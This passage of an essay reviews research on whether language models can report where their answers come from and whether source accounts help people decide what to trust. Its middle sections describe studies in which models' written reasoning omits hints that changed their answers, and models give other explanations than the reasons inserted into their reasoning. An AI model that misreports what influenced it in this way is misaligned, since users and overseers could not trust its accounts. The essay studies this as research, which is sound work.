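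On half the trials, the model received two related words and had to copy the second. On the other half, it received only the first word and had to supply the second itself. It then had to say whether the second word was external (supplied) or internal (self-generated), and how confident it was. In the first experiment, each trial was complete before the next began, and every model correctly identified all the words it had generated. This was easy because the word was still nearby in the context. Accuracy for supplied words varied more. Llama 3.3 got between 94 and 100 per cent right, depending on whether it did everything in one message or in several, but the smallest Gemma got only 48 per cent in one version of the test. Many errors began when a model wrote a different word instead of copying the supplied one, which made the question about its source hard to answer correctly.

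The second experiment put a delay between the words and the questions. A model first went through 10 or 20 word pairs, and only then answered questions about where the words had come from. In some conversations it also received feedback on whether each response was right. On average, the models now did better with supplied words, at 66 per cent, than with their own, at 48 per cent. These averages conceal the effect of feedback:

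| Condition | Supplied words | Self-generated words | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

A model that always answered "external" would get every supplied word right and every self-generated word wrong, for an average of 50 per cent. The gap without feedback is therefore mostly a bias towards "external", which people have too. One version of Gemma got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 conversations. Feedback removed the bias on average, but didn't make the models better at telling the sources apart.

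The averages also hide large differences between models. Ranjan and colleagues used a standard measure of discrimination, *d*′, which is zero for guessing:

*d*′ = z(share of self-generated words called internal) − z(share of supplied words called internal)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Most models scored about zero without feedback, but Llama 3.3 scored 2.0 in the shorter conversations, which corresponds to about 84 per cent correct for a model with no bias. With feedback its score rose to 2.3, but its confidence became misleading. In random pairs of one correct and one wrong judgement, its confidence was higher for the correct one only about a third of the time. Feedback made the smallest Gemma tend to swap the labels, giving it a score of −0.95, though it could still partly tell the sources apart. Feedback also made the models copy supplied words less reliably.

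None of these were frontier models, and stronger ones might do much better. The researchers also left the context length at the software's default, so if any of the longer conversations exceeded it, the model may no longer have had access to the earliest words. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on a model's memory for who said what when chat software already marks which messages came from the user and ordinary code can look this up.

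### Does the model know more than an onlooker?

The wider dispute is over whether language models can introspect, or detect and report their own internal states. Much of it concerns *privileged access*, having information about oneself that an outside observer lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Comsa and Shanahan had reported this apparent introspection, but later work found that the model's report followed the style of the text rather than the setting, so anyone who read the text could have made the same guess.

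*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence that models have privileged access to themselves as mixed. In one experiment it covers, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. However, Song and colleagues found no such advantage when models judged whether sentences were grammatical. The models' judgements matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) claims that frontier models do have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they tend to respond. But knowing how one tends to respond is different from knowing where a particular answer came from.

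Lindsey's experiments at Anthropic in 2025 come closer to testing source reports. In one, he inserted words Claude had not chosen into its reply. Claude was more likely to accept them as intentional if he had also injected the matching concept into its internal state beforehand. In another, he told Claude that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its mind and asked whether it could detect one. Claude sometimes could, and it rarely reported an injection when there wasn't one.

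Singh and colleagues argue that the model might only notice that something is odd, so this doesn't show that it can detect changes to its internal states specifically. They repeated the second experiment on open models and added a condition in which, instead of changing the model's state directly, they used the prompt to instruct it to be obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they also often reported an injected thought when there was only the odd instruction. When asked to choose between a changed prompt, a changed internal state and no change, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no change".

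Another of their tests concerns how a model chooses between its context and its own knowledge. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly each of two conflicting answers, such as Paris and Rome, was present inside a model. Given some examples, the model could predict which of three levels the strength would fall into with 42 to 54 per cent accuracy. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on only the model's initial representations of two of the names, without the rest of the prompt, and these were right 50 to 57 per cent of the time. The model could therefore have made its predictions without any access to its own deliberations. It may have used something as simple as how common the names are.

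To credit a model with introspection, Singh and colleagues require both privileged access and evidence that the model represents its own states as states of its own. They point out that a simple rule could reliably print "my activations were altered" whenever some number inside the model became too large, without any real self-monitoring. A source report can likewise be reliable without introspection in this strong sense, and a reliable report is enough for a partner who wants to know where the building assistant got its information.

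Privileged access matters more in practice, because without it, asking the model adds nothing to reading the conversation. The transplants show that the source reports depended on hidden state, since no visible word changed. But in the unedited runs, someone who read the document and the answer could have given all four expected reports. The dependence on hidden state would help the partner when the visible text is a poor guide to the model's sources, and the experiment didn't establish how accurate the reports are in such cases.

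### Whether stated reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning shows what influenced the answer, a separate source report may be unnecessary. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions its influence.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, another that the model had given it in an earlier conversation, and another that someone had obtained the answer key without permission. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of these cases.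 Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, the professor 53.9 per cent and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5 per cent. The low rate for earlier answers is the most worrying for an assistant with a memory, which may often rely on what it said before.

The figures depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. For those above, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale words, and a panel of three other models decided the remaining cases. It put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7, and the rate for the professor hint at 97.3 instead of 53.9. A model can mention the professor without stating that the professor's opinion changed its answer. The wording of the hints seems to matter too. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of hints in Young's test but 39 per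 cent in an earlier one, and Young thinks his more explicit hints may be part of the reason.

Users often see only the final answer. A rougher count based on keywords found mentions of the hints in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. Nobody had asked the models for a source, and there is little reason to give one in a short answer to a multiple-choice question, so the gap may not mean that models suppress the acknowledgement, as Young suggests.

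Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, did ask. They had three models produce lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and inserted a sentence into the model's own reasoning telling it to leave out an obvious choice. Some sentences gave a plausible reason, for instance that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Others gave an extreme one, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Without the insertion, the models included the obvious choice more than 99 per cent of the time. With it, they included it between 7 and 44 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked why the item was missing and counted how often the model gave the inserted reason as its own:

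| Model | Plausible reason | Extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The models usually gave a different explanation, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. This is much like what Nisbett and Wilson described in people. If the software had removed the earlier reasoning before the follow-up question, the models couldn't have known about the inserted sentence, but at least one published reply describes it. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 are probably somewhat too low, because the researchers seem to have asked the follow-up question even when the model had kept the item on its list. That can't explain the results for the Qwen models, because they nearly always left the item out.

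Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because no short text could mention everything that affected an answer. In their hint test on three small models, at least 80 per cent of the reasoning texts did not mention the hint. But when they replaced such texts with an ellipsis, the answer often changed, so the reasoning had contributed to it. They also found that part of a hint's influence can pass through reasoning that never mentions it. For example, a hint that gives a professor's opinion might prompt the model to produce arguments for one option, and those arguments might then lead it to choose that option.

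They also asked how likely the model was to mention the hint at least once in several attempts. If *c* of *n* sampled texts mention it, the chance of finding a mention among *k* of them is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* texts from *n*. With 16 attempts, one model reached almost 90 per cent for the professor hint, although the others stayed below 50 and more attempts hardly helped with two other kinds of hint. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that many omissions come from compression. But the formula gives higher values for larger *k* whenever some texts mention the hint and others don't. If two texts in ten mention it, the chance is 20 per cent for one attempt and 67 per cent for four.

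Their distinction is fair, and it means that not every omission makes an account false. It is less helpful to someone asking for a source. If the assistant gives sound arguments for expecting the door to be locked but omits the visitor's email that made it look for those arguments, the reasoning it gives may be faithful, but it leaves out what the partner asked about. The partner also usually gets one reply rather than sixteen.

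Most of these tests use misleading hints, because a change to a wrong answer is easy to detect. *CRoS* (2026), for example, counts only cases where the model was right without the hint, and uses open-ended questions so that the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance. But a building assistant normally works from correct information. Young cites Cornish and Rogers's study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If that holds more widely, tests with misleading hints may make models look more open about their sources than they usually are.

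### How to test a source report

To find out whether source reports are accurate, someone has to compare them with a separate measurement of what affected the answers. Deleting parts of the context, as ContextCite does, provides one. Suppose a researcher tests 100 answers, and 80 of them change when the document is removed. A model that always reported "the document" would be right 80 per cent of the time, although its reports would carry no information. The researcher therefore needs two figures:

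- the share of "document" reports among the 80 answers that changed
- the share of "document" reports among the 20 that didn't

Only a large gap between them would show that the reports distinguish the two cases. The 20 should include many in which the document states the answer but the model would have given it anyway, since these test whether the model reports the sources it used or just the sources it had available. The researcher should also remove items together, in case either of two would have been enough to produce the answer, and should let the model report more than one source.

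The researcher would next give the same conversations to a second model that has had a chance to learn how the first one behaves, and ask it to guess the source. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) proposes this kind of comparison as a test for privileged access. If the second model's guesses were just as good, the first model's reports could still be accurate, but the partner would gain nothing by asking the first model rather than another reader. The researcher would also have to vary the wording of the question, include realistic documents and delays, and keep the runs in which the first model gave an unexpected report.

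Experiments on the internal trace can still show why the reports are accurate and when they are likely to fail. A model that guesses from the visible text will probably fail when the text is misleading, while one that uses a trace of what influenced its answer might not. *Interventional Training* trains a model to make its reports depend more on its internal state, but this improves the reports only if that state records what influenced the answer.

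An accurate report of "context" or "knowledge" would still leave out much of what a partner wants to know. If Ana's message, the handbook and a visitor's email were all in the assistant's context, "context" would be the right report for an answer based on any of them, and the technician would still have to find out which one to correct.

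## Whether accounts of sources help people judge what to trust

Suppose the assistant correctly tells the courier that Ana reported the rule about the north door in March. This account is useful tonight only if it helps the courier make a better decision about whether to walk round to the south entrance. To test whether it does, researchers have to separate trust from reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice about what to do. The courier may distrust the assistant but still follow its advice, because trying the north door means getting wet. Reliance is *appropriate* when the partner accepts the system's correct claims and rejects its incorrect ones.

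An account of sources can make people rely more on a learner without making them much better at judging which answers to trust. Suppose a learner answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Without an account, its partner accepts 56 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. With an account, the partner accepts 63 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The partner accepts 13 more answers in total, but the number of answers correctly accepted or rejected rises only from 74 to 75.

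| | Without the account | With the account |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 12 | 18 |
| All answers accepted | 68 | 81 |
| Correct decisions | 56 + 18 = 74 | 63 + 12 = 75 |

The partner accepts 13 more answers but makes only one more correct decision, because the six extra wrong answers nearly cancel out the seven extra right ones. A study that measured only acceptance would make this account look very helpful. The change in correct decisions is

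0.10 × (number of right answers) − 0.20 × (number of wrong answers)

For a learner that gets only 60 answers right, this comes to 6 − 8 = −2, so the same account would do harm. The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If acting on a wrong answer is twice as bad as ignoring a right one, the account does harm even for a learner that gets 70 right.

### Explanations and sources beside an answer

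Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured these effects with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw one answer from "Theta", a fictitious language model. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. An answer could come with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Each explanation was a paragraph of supporting facts, which need not describe how a model reached the answer.

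| What came with the answer | Participants agreed when Theta was right | Participants agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When participants saw only an answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. As with the account in the example above, explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was statistically significant (*p* = 0.002).

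Since Theta was right half the time, participants reached the correct answer 44.5 per cent of the time with neither explanations nor sources, 47.7 per cent with explanations and 52.6 per cent with sources. This ranking depends on the model's accuracy. If people responded in the same way to a model that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would be correct 72.1 per cent of the time with explanations and 69.2 per cent with sources, though they might treat a more accurate model differently.

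Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they judged what to trust. When Theta was wrong, seeing sources made people less likely to agree with it but raised their confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

Participants agreed with 69.7 per cent of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3 per cent of those whose explanations were consistent. Theta's explanation for its wrong answer about Brazil, for example, gave populations of about 213 million for the country and 430 million for the continent, which would put roughly half of the continent's people in Brazil. The contradictions occurred in answers to only three questions, and participants may have agreed less often because those questions were easier. Still, removing contradictions from a system's explanations could remove one of the few clues that an answer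 is wrong.

### What happened when people checked

Most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a source. Of the 308, 189 clicked on none, and 45 clicked on at least one every time they could. People who clicked spent about twice as long on the question and did better:

| | Correct after clicking | Correct without clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 81.7% | 74.8% |
| Theta was wrong | 37.0% | 24.2% |

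Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click. Even after clicking, participants gave the wrong answer 63 per cent of the time when Theta was wrong, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, studied trust instead of reliance. Each of 303 online participants asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw valid citations, which a web search had found for that answer, and others saw citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

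Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both increases over no citations were statistically significant but small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference between one citation and five was not significant. In a regression that controlled for age, education and similar factors, adding citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and making them random lowered it by 0.27.

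Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the evidence seems thin. In their regression, trust is only about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none. The analysis also appears to treat some 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

Participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8 per cent. Holding the mouse over a citation to see its web address counted as checking, even if they didn't read the page. They had less trust in the answers they checked, perhaps because doubt had made them check. Answers whose random citations they had checked scored 7.55, which was not significantly different from the score for answers with no citations. Seeing an irrelevant address didn't noticeably lower their trust in later answers.

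### When a source seems to support a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after reading an answer from a system called CORA and the medical texts it had retrieved. They judged whether each text supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

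To measure appropriate reliance, the researchers looked only at cases where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right:

relative AI reliance = (wrong answers changed to CORA's right answer) / (cases where the physician was wrong and CORA was right)

relative self-reliance = (right answers kept) / (cases where the physician was right and CORA was wrong)

Both should be as close to 100 per cent as possible. Overall they were 64.3 and 64.6 per cent, but they varied greatly with how the physician judged the sources:

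| Physician's judgment | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one source supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No source supported it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign support at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have been more likely to see support for it. The study also compared working alone with seeing both CORA's answer and its sources, so it can't show how much of the overall improvement came from the sources.

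People can also trust a system less without relying on it measurably less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links the claims in a language model's answers about research papers to evidence. Its 26 participants trusted the model 0.44 standard deviations less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on it (*p* = 0.313) and their confidence (*p* = 0.525) didn't change significantly. A study this small could have missed a modest change in reliance. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), participants compared pairs of answers and didn't always trust the better one more. Naming sources had the strongest positive effect on trust, but only for factual or technical questions.

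### A learner that shows its reasons

In these studies people judged finished answers. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, were interested in whether people can tell what a learner is learning while they teach it. Their method, caipi, works in rounds:

1. The learner picks an example it is unsure about and predicts its label.
2. A program called LIME estimates which parts of the example mattered most to the prediction.
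3. The user corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the reasons are wrong, the user marks the parts that shouldn't have mattered.
4. For each marked part, the program makes copies of the example that have the same label but a different value for that part. The learner then trains on the copies as well.

LIME works much like ContextCite, except that altered versions closer to the original example count for more. It chooses the weights of a simple sum to minimise

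total of: closeness to the original example × (learner's output − weighted sum)²

The explanation consists of the parts with the largest weights. The learner learns from the copies in the last step that the label stays the same when a marked part changes, so that part stops being useful for prediction.

Teso and Kersting tested the corrections on images of fashion products. Each image had a patch in one corner whose shade revealed the product's category during training but was random in the test. Without corrections, a neural network relied on the patches and got 48 per cent of the test images right. Adding one altered copy of each training image as a correction raised this to 82 per cent, and adding five raised it to 86. The corrections were simulated and always accurate, whereas people would sometimes make mistakes.

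In a separate, much smaller user study, seventeen students on an introductory deep-learning course watched a learner sort tiny black-and-white images but didn't correct it. The true rule was that an image is positive if its two top corners are white. All three sessions showed the same images and the same predictions, of which the first three were wrong and the last two right. The first session had no explanations. In the second, the pixels highlighted as explanations settled on the two top corners, and in the third they didn't.

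| Students who answered yes | No explanations | Explanations reached the right rule | Explanations did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it learn to classify correctly? | 64.7% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Did it learn the right rule? | 35.3% | 64.7% | 11.8% |
| Would you like to test it on ten more images? | 82.4% | 70.6% | 41.2% |

Teso and Kersting conclude that explanations adjust trust appropriately. If the highlighted pixels are the ones the learner used, it is sensible to distrust a learner that gets the right label from the wrong pixels, since it will probably fail on new images. But the students could not check whether the learner had used those pixels, and a false explanation that pointed to the top corners would presumably have reassured them just as well. It is also a concern that fewer students wanted to test the learner after seeing bad explanations (third row), since a test could have shown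 whether their distrust was justified.

### Robots and memories that people can inspect

In a later study, *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people shared control of an assistive robot that had to infer what they wanted it to do. When the robot showed or announced the goal it had inferred, people had to correct it less often. Showing its probabilities for all the possible goals did not consistently improve coordination or trust. This is a reason for the building assistant to start with one useful fact about a belief and keep the full provenance record for people who ask.

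Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users. Most were unpleasantly surprised by what it had remembered about them, and they wanted to see and control more of what it stored. Their surprise is understandable, because ChatGPT saves most memories without being asked. In the data that Zannettou analysed, only 25 of 80 users had ever requested a memory update.

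Not everyone wants more detail. In interviews for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), five participants discussed a visible record of what an assistant stores and where the information in an answer comes from, but one of them thought that controls over what sessions share would "probably be overwhelming".

Control may affect trust more than information does. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) compared four versions of a coaching robot. A version that revealed little about how it handled personal data but gave users control scored 4.46 for trust, while one that revealed more but gave no control scored 4.10. These figures concern privacy, and higher trust doesn't show that people can tell the robot's good advice from its bad advice.

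### How close the evidence comes to a belief's origin

None of these studies tested whether knowing where a learner acquired a belief helps people decide if it is true. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It describes a chatbot that analyses records of website visits, with software that saves each step of the calculation. In one example, the chatbot reports that 31.3 per cent of users abandoned their purchases. A reader who points at the number sees that the software selected mobile users in South Africa, found that 67.3 per cent of them added something to the cart and 36 per cent reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first.

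Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 people each, who saw claims with these steps, with program code or with no explanation. In the first experiment, every claim was correct, and people rated the claims as more accurate with the steps than with no explanation. The second included deliberate errors, and people rated the incorrect claims as less accurate with the steps than with code or no explanation. Appropriate reliance requires both effects, but they come from different experiments, and the ratings don't show what people would have done.

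| Study | What the account described | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Supporting facts, and web pages found separately from the answer | Agreement and accuracy |
| Ding and colleagues | Web pages found after the answer, or unrelated ones | Trust |
| Chanda and colleagues | Texts the system retrieved before answering | Accuracy and changed answers |
| Teso and Kersting | Parts of an image that affected a prediction | Belief that the learner had learned |
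| Belsare and colleagues | The robot's estimate of the user's goal | Coordination and trust |
| Law and colleagues | Steps that computed a claim | Perceived accuracy |

The results for citations may not apply to origins, because a belief's true origin will often contain the same error as the belief. Kim and colleagues took Theta's answers from ChatGPT and its sources from a separate search, so the sources could contradict a wrong answer. Forty-five participants wrote that they had overruled Theta because of such a contradiction. But if the assistant is wrong about the north door because Ana's message is out of date, the courier can open the message and find exactly what the assistant said. The physicians were in a similar position when a text seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, and they usually deferred to it.

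The date of Ana's message can still help, but only someone who knows the hours have changed will see it as a warning. Law and colleagues' readers could use the steps alone to spot a badly chosen group of users or a wrong subtraction.

### Accounts that help someone correct the learner

Accounts of sources could help whoever maintains the system correct its memory, even if they did nothing for the person asking. The experiments above measure only one person's decision about one answer. When many people ask a building's assistant about the same door, a correction to its memory benefits everyone who asks later.

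This makes low rates of checking less discouraging. Suppose the rule about the north door is wrong, one person in ten opens its source, and a third of those notice the problem. Each question then has a 1 in 30 chance of exposing the error, and the chance that somebody has found it after *n* questions is

1 − (29/30)ⁿ

This is about 49 per cent after 20 questions and 82 per cent after 50. The calculation assumes that people check independently and report what they find, and that someone acts on the report. If nobody can edit the entry, earlier visitors' checks don't help later ones.

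*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) argues that people should be able to inspect what a companion chatbot remembers and remove its inaccurate assumptions. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) describes a memory that records how each item entered it and why the system deleted items, so that administrators can find the cause of a lapse and change the rules. These design arguments don't measure how often people find and fix mistakes.

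The best experimental support comes from studies of teaching. Teso and Kersting's simulated corrections greatly improved their image classifier, and Park and colleagues' truck learner usually made fewer mistakes when it explained itself to its teacher. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot that carries a mug of coffee shows how it would move or says what it doesn't understand, and the researchers also measure how much the person's next demonstration improves what it has learned.

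People can also use corrections to test an account. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes an interface that shows a chatbot's guesses about its user, such as their age, and lets the user change a guess and regenerate the answer. This works like deleting Ana's message and asking about the door again.

A system can be accountable without showing every record to every partner. A technician or an auditor can use a log that the courier never sees to find out who supplied a false claim or which program altered it. But they need a more complete record than the courier does. If a technician deletes Ana's message because it is the only listed source, a copy may remain in the store and keep producing the same answer.

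### When an incomplete account is worse than none

Critics can argue that an incomplete account does more harm than no account at all. None of these experiments tested this by removing an important fact from a true account and checking whether people accepted more wrong answers, but some of the results suggest they would.

People seem to treat a missing source as a warning. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 29 participants wrote that they had given a different answer from Theta's when it had no sources. An account that omits the important source removes this warning without giving the partner the information they need. It may also stop them from asking for it. For example, a courier who hears that the caretaker said so may never ask when she said it. When Theta was wrong and gave only an answer, 65.3 per cent of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 47.1 per cent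 when it gave sources and 27.6 per cent when it gave an explanation.

People may also read a list of supporting sources as a description of how the system reached its answer. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while they used ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses at least partly described how it had reached its answers, and one said that a citation implies the information came from that source. Someone who reads ChatGPT's list of memory sources this way could conclude that a chat missing from the list had no effect on the answer.

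However, participants in Kim and colleagues' main experiment agreed less with wrong answers when shown sources, even though the answers did not come from those sources and most participants never opened them. An account can therefore leave out a great deal and still help. It is most likely to do more harm than giving no account when it omits the fact that would have changed the partner's mind, as the change of hours might have changed the courier's.
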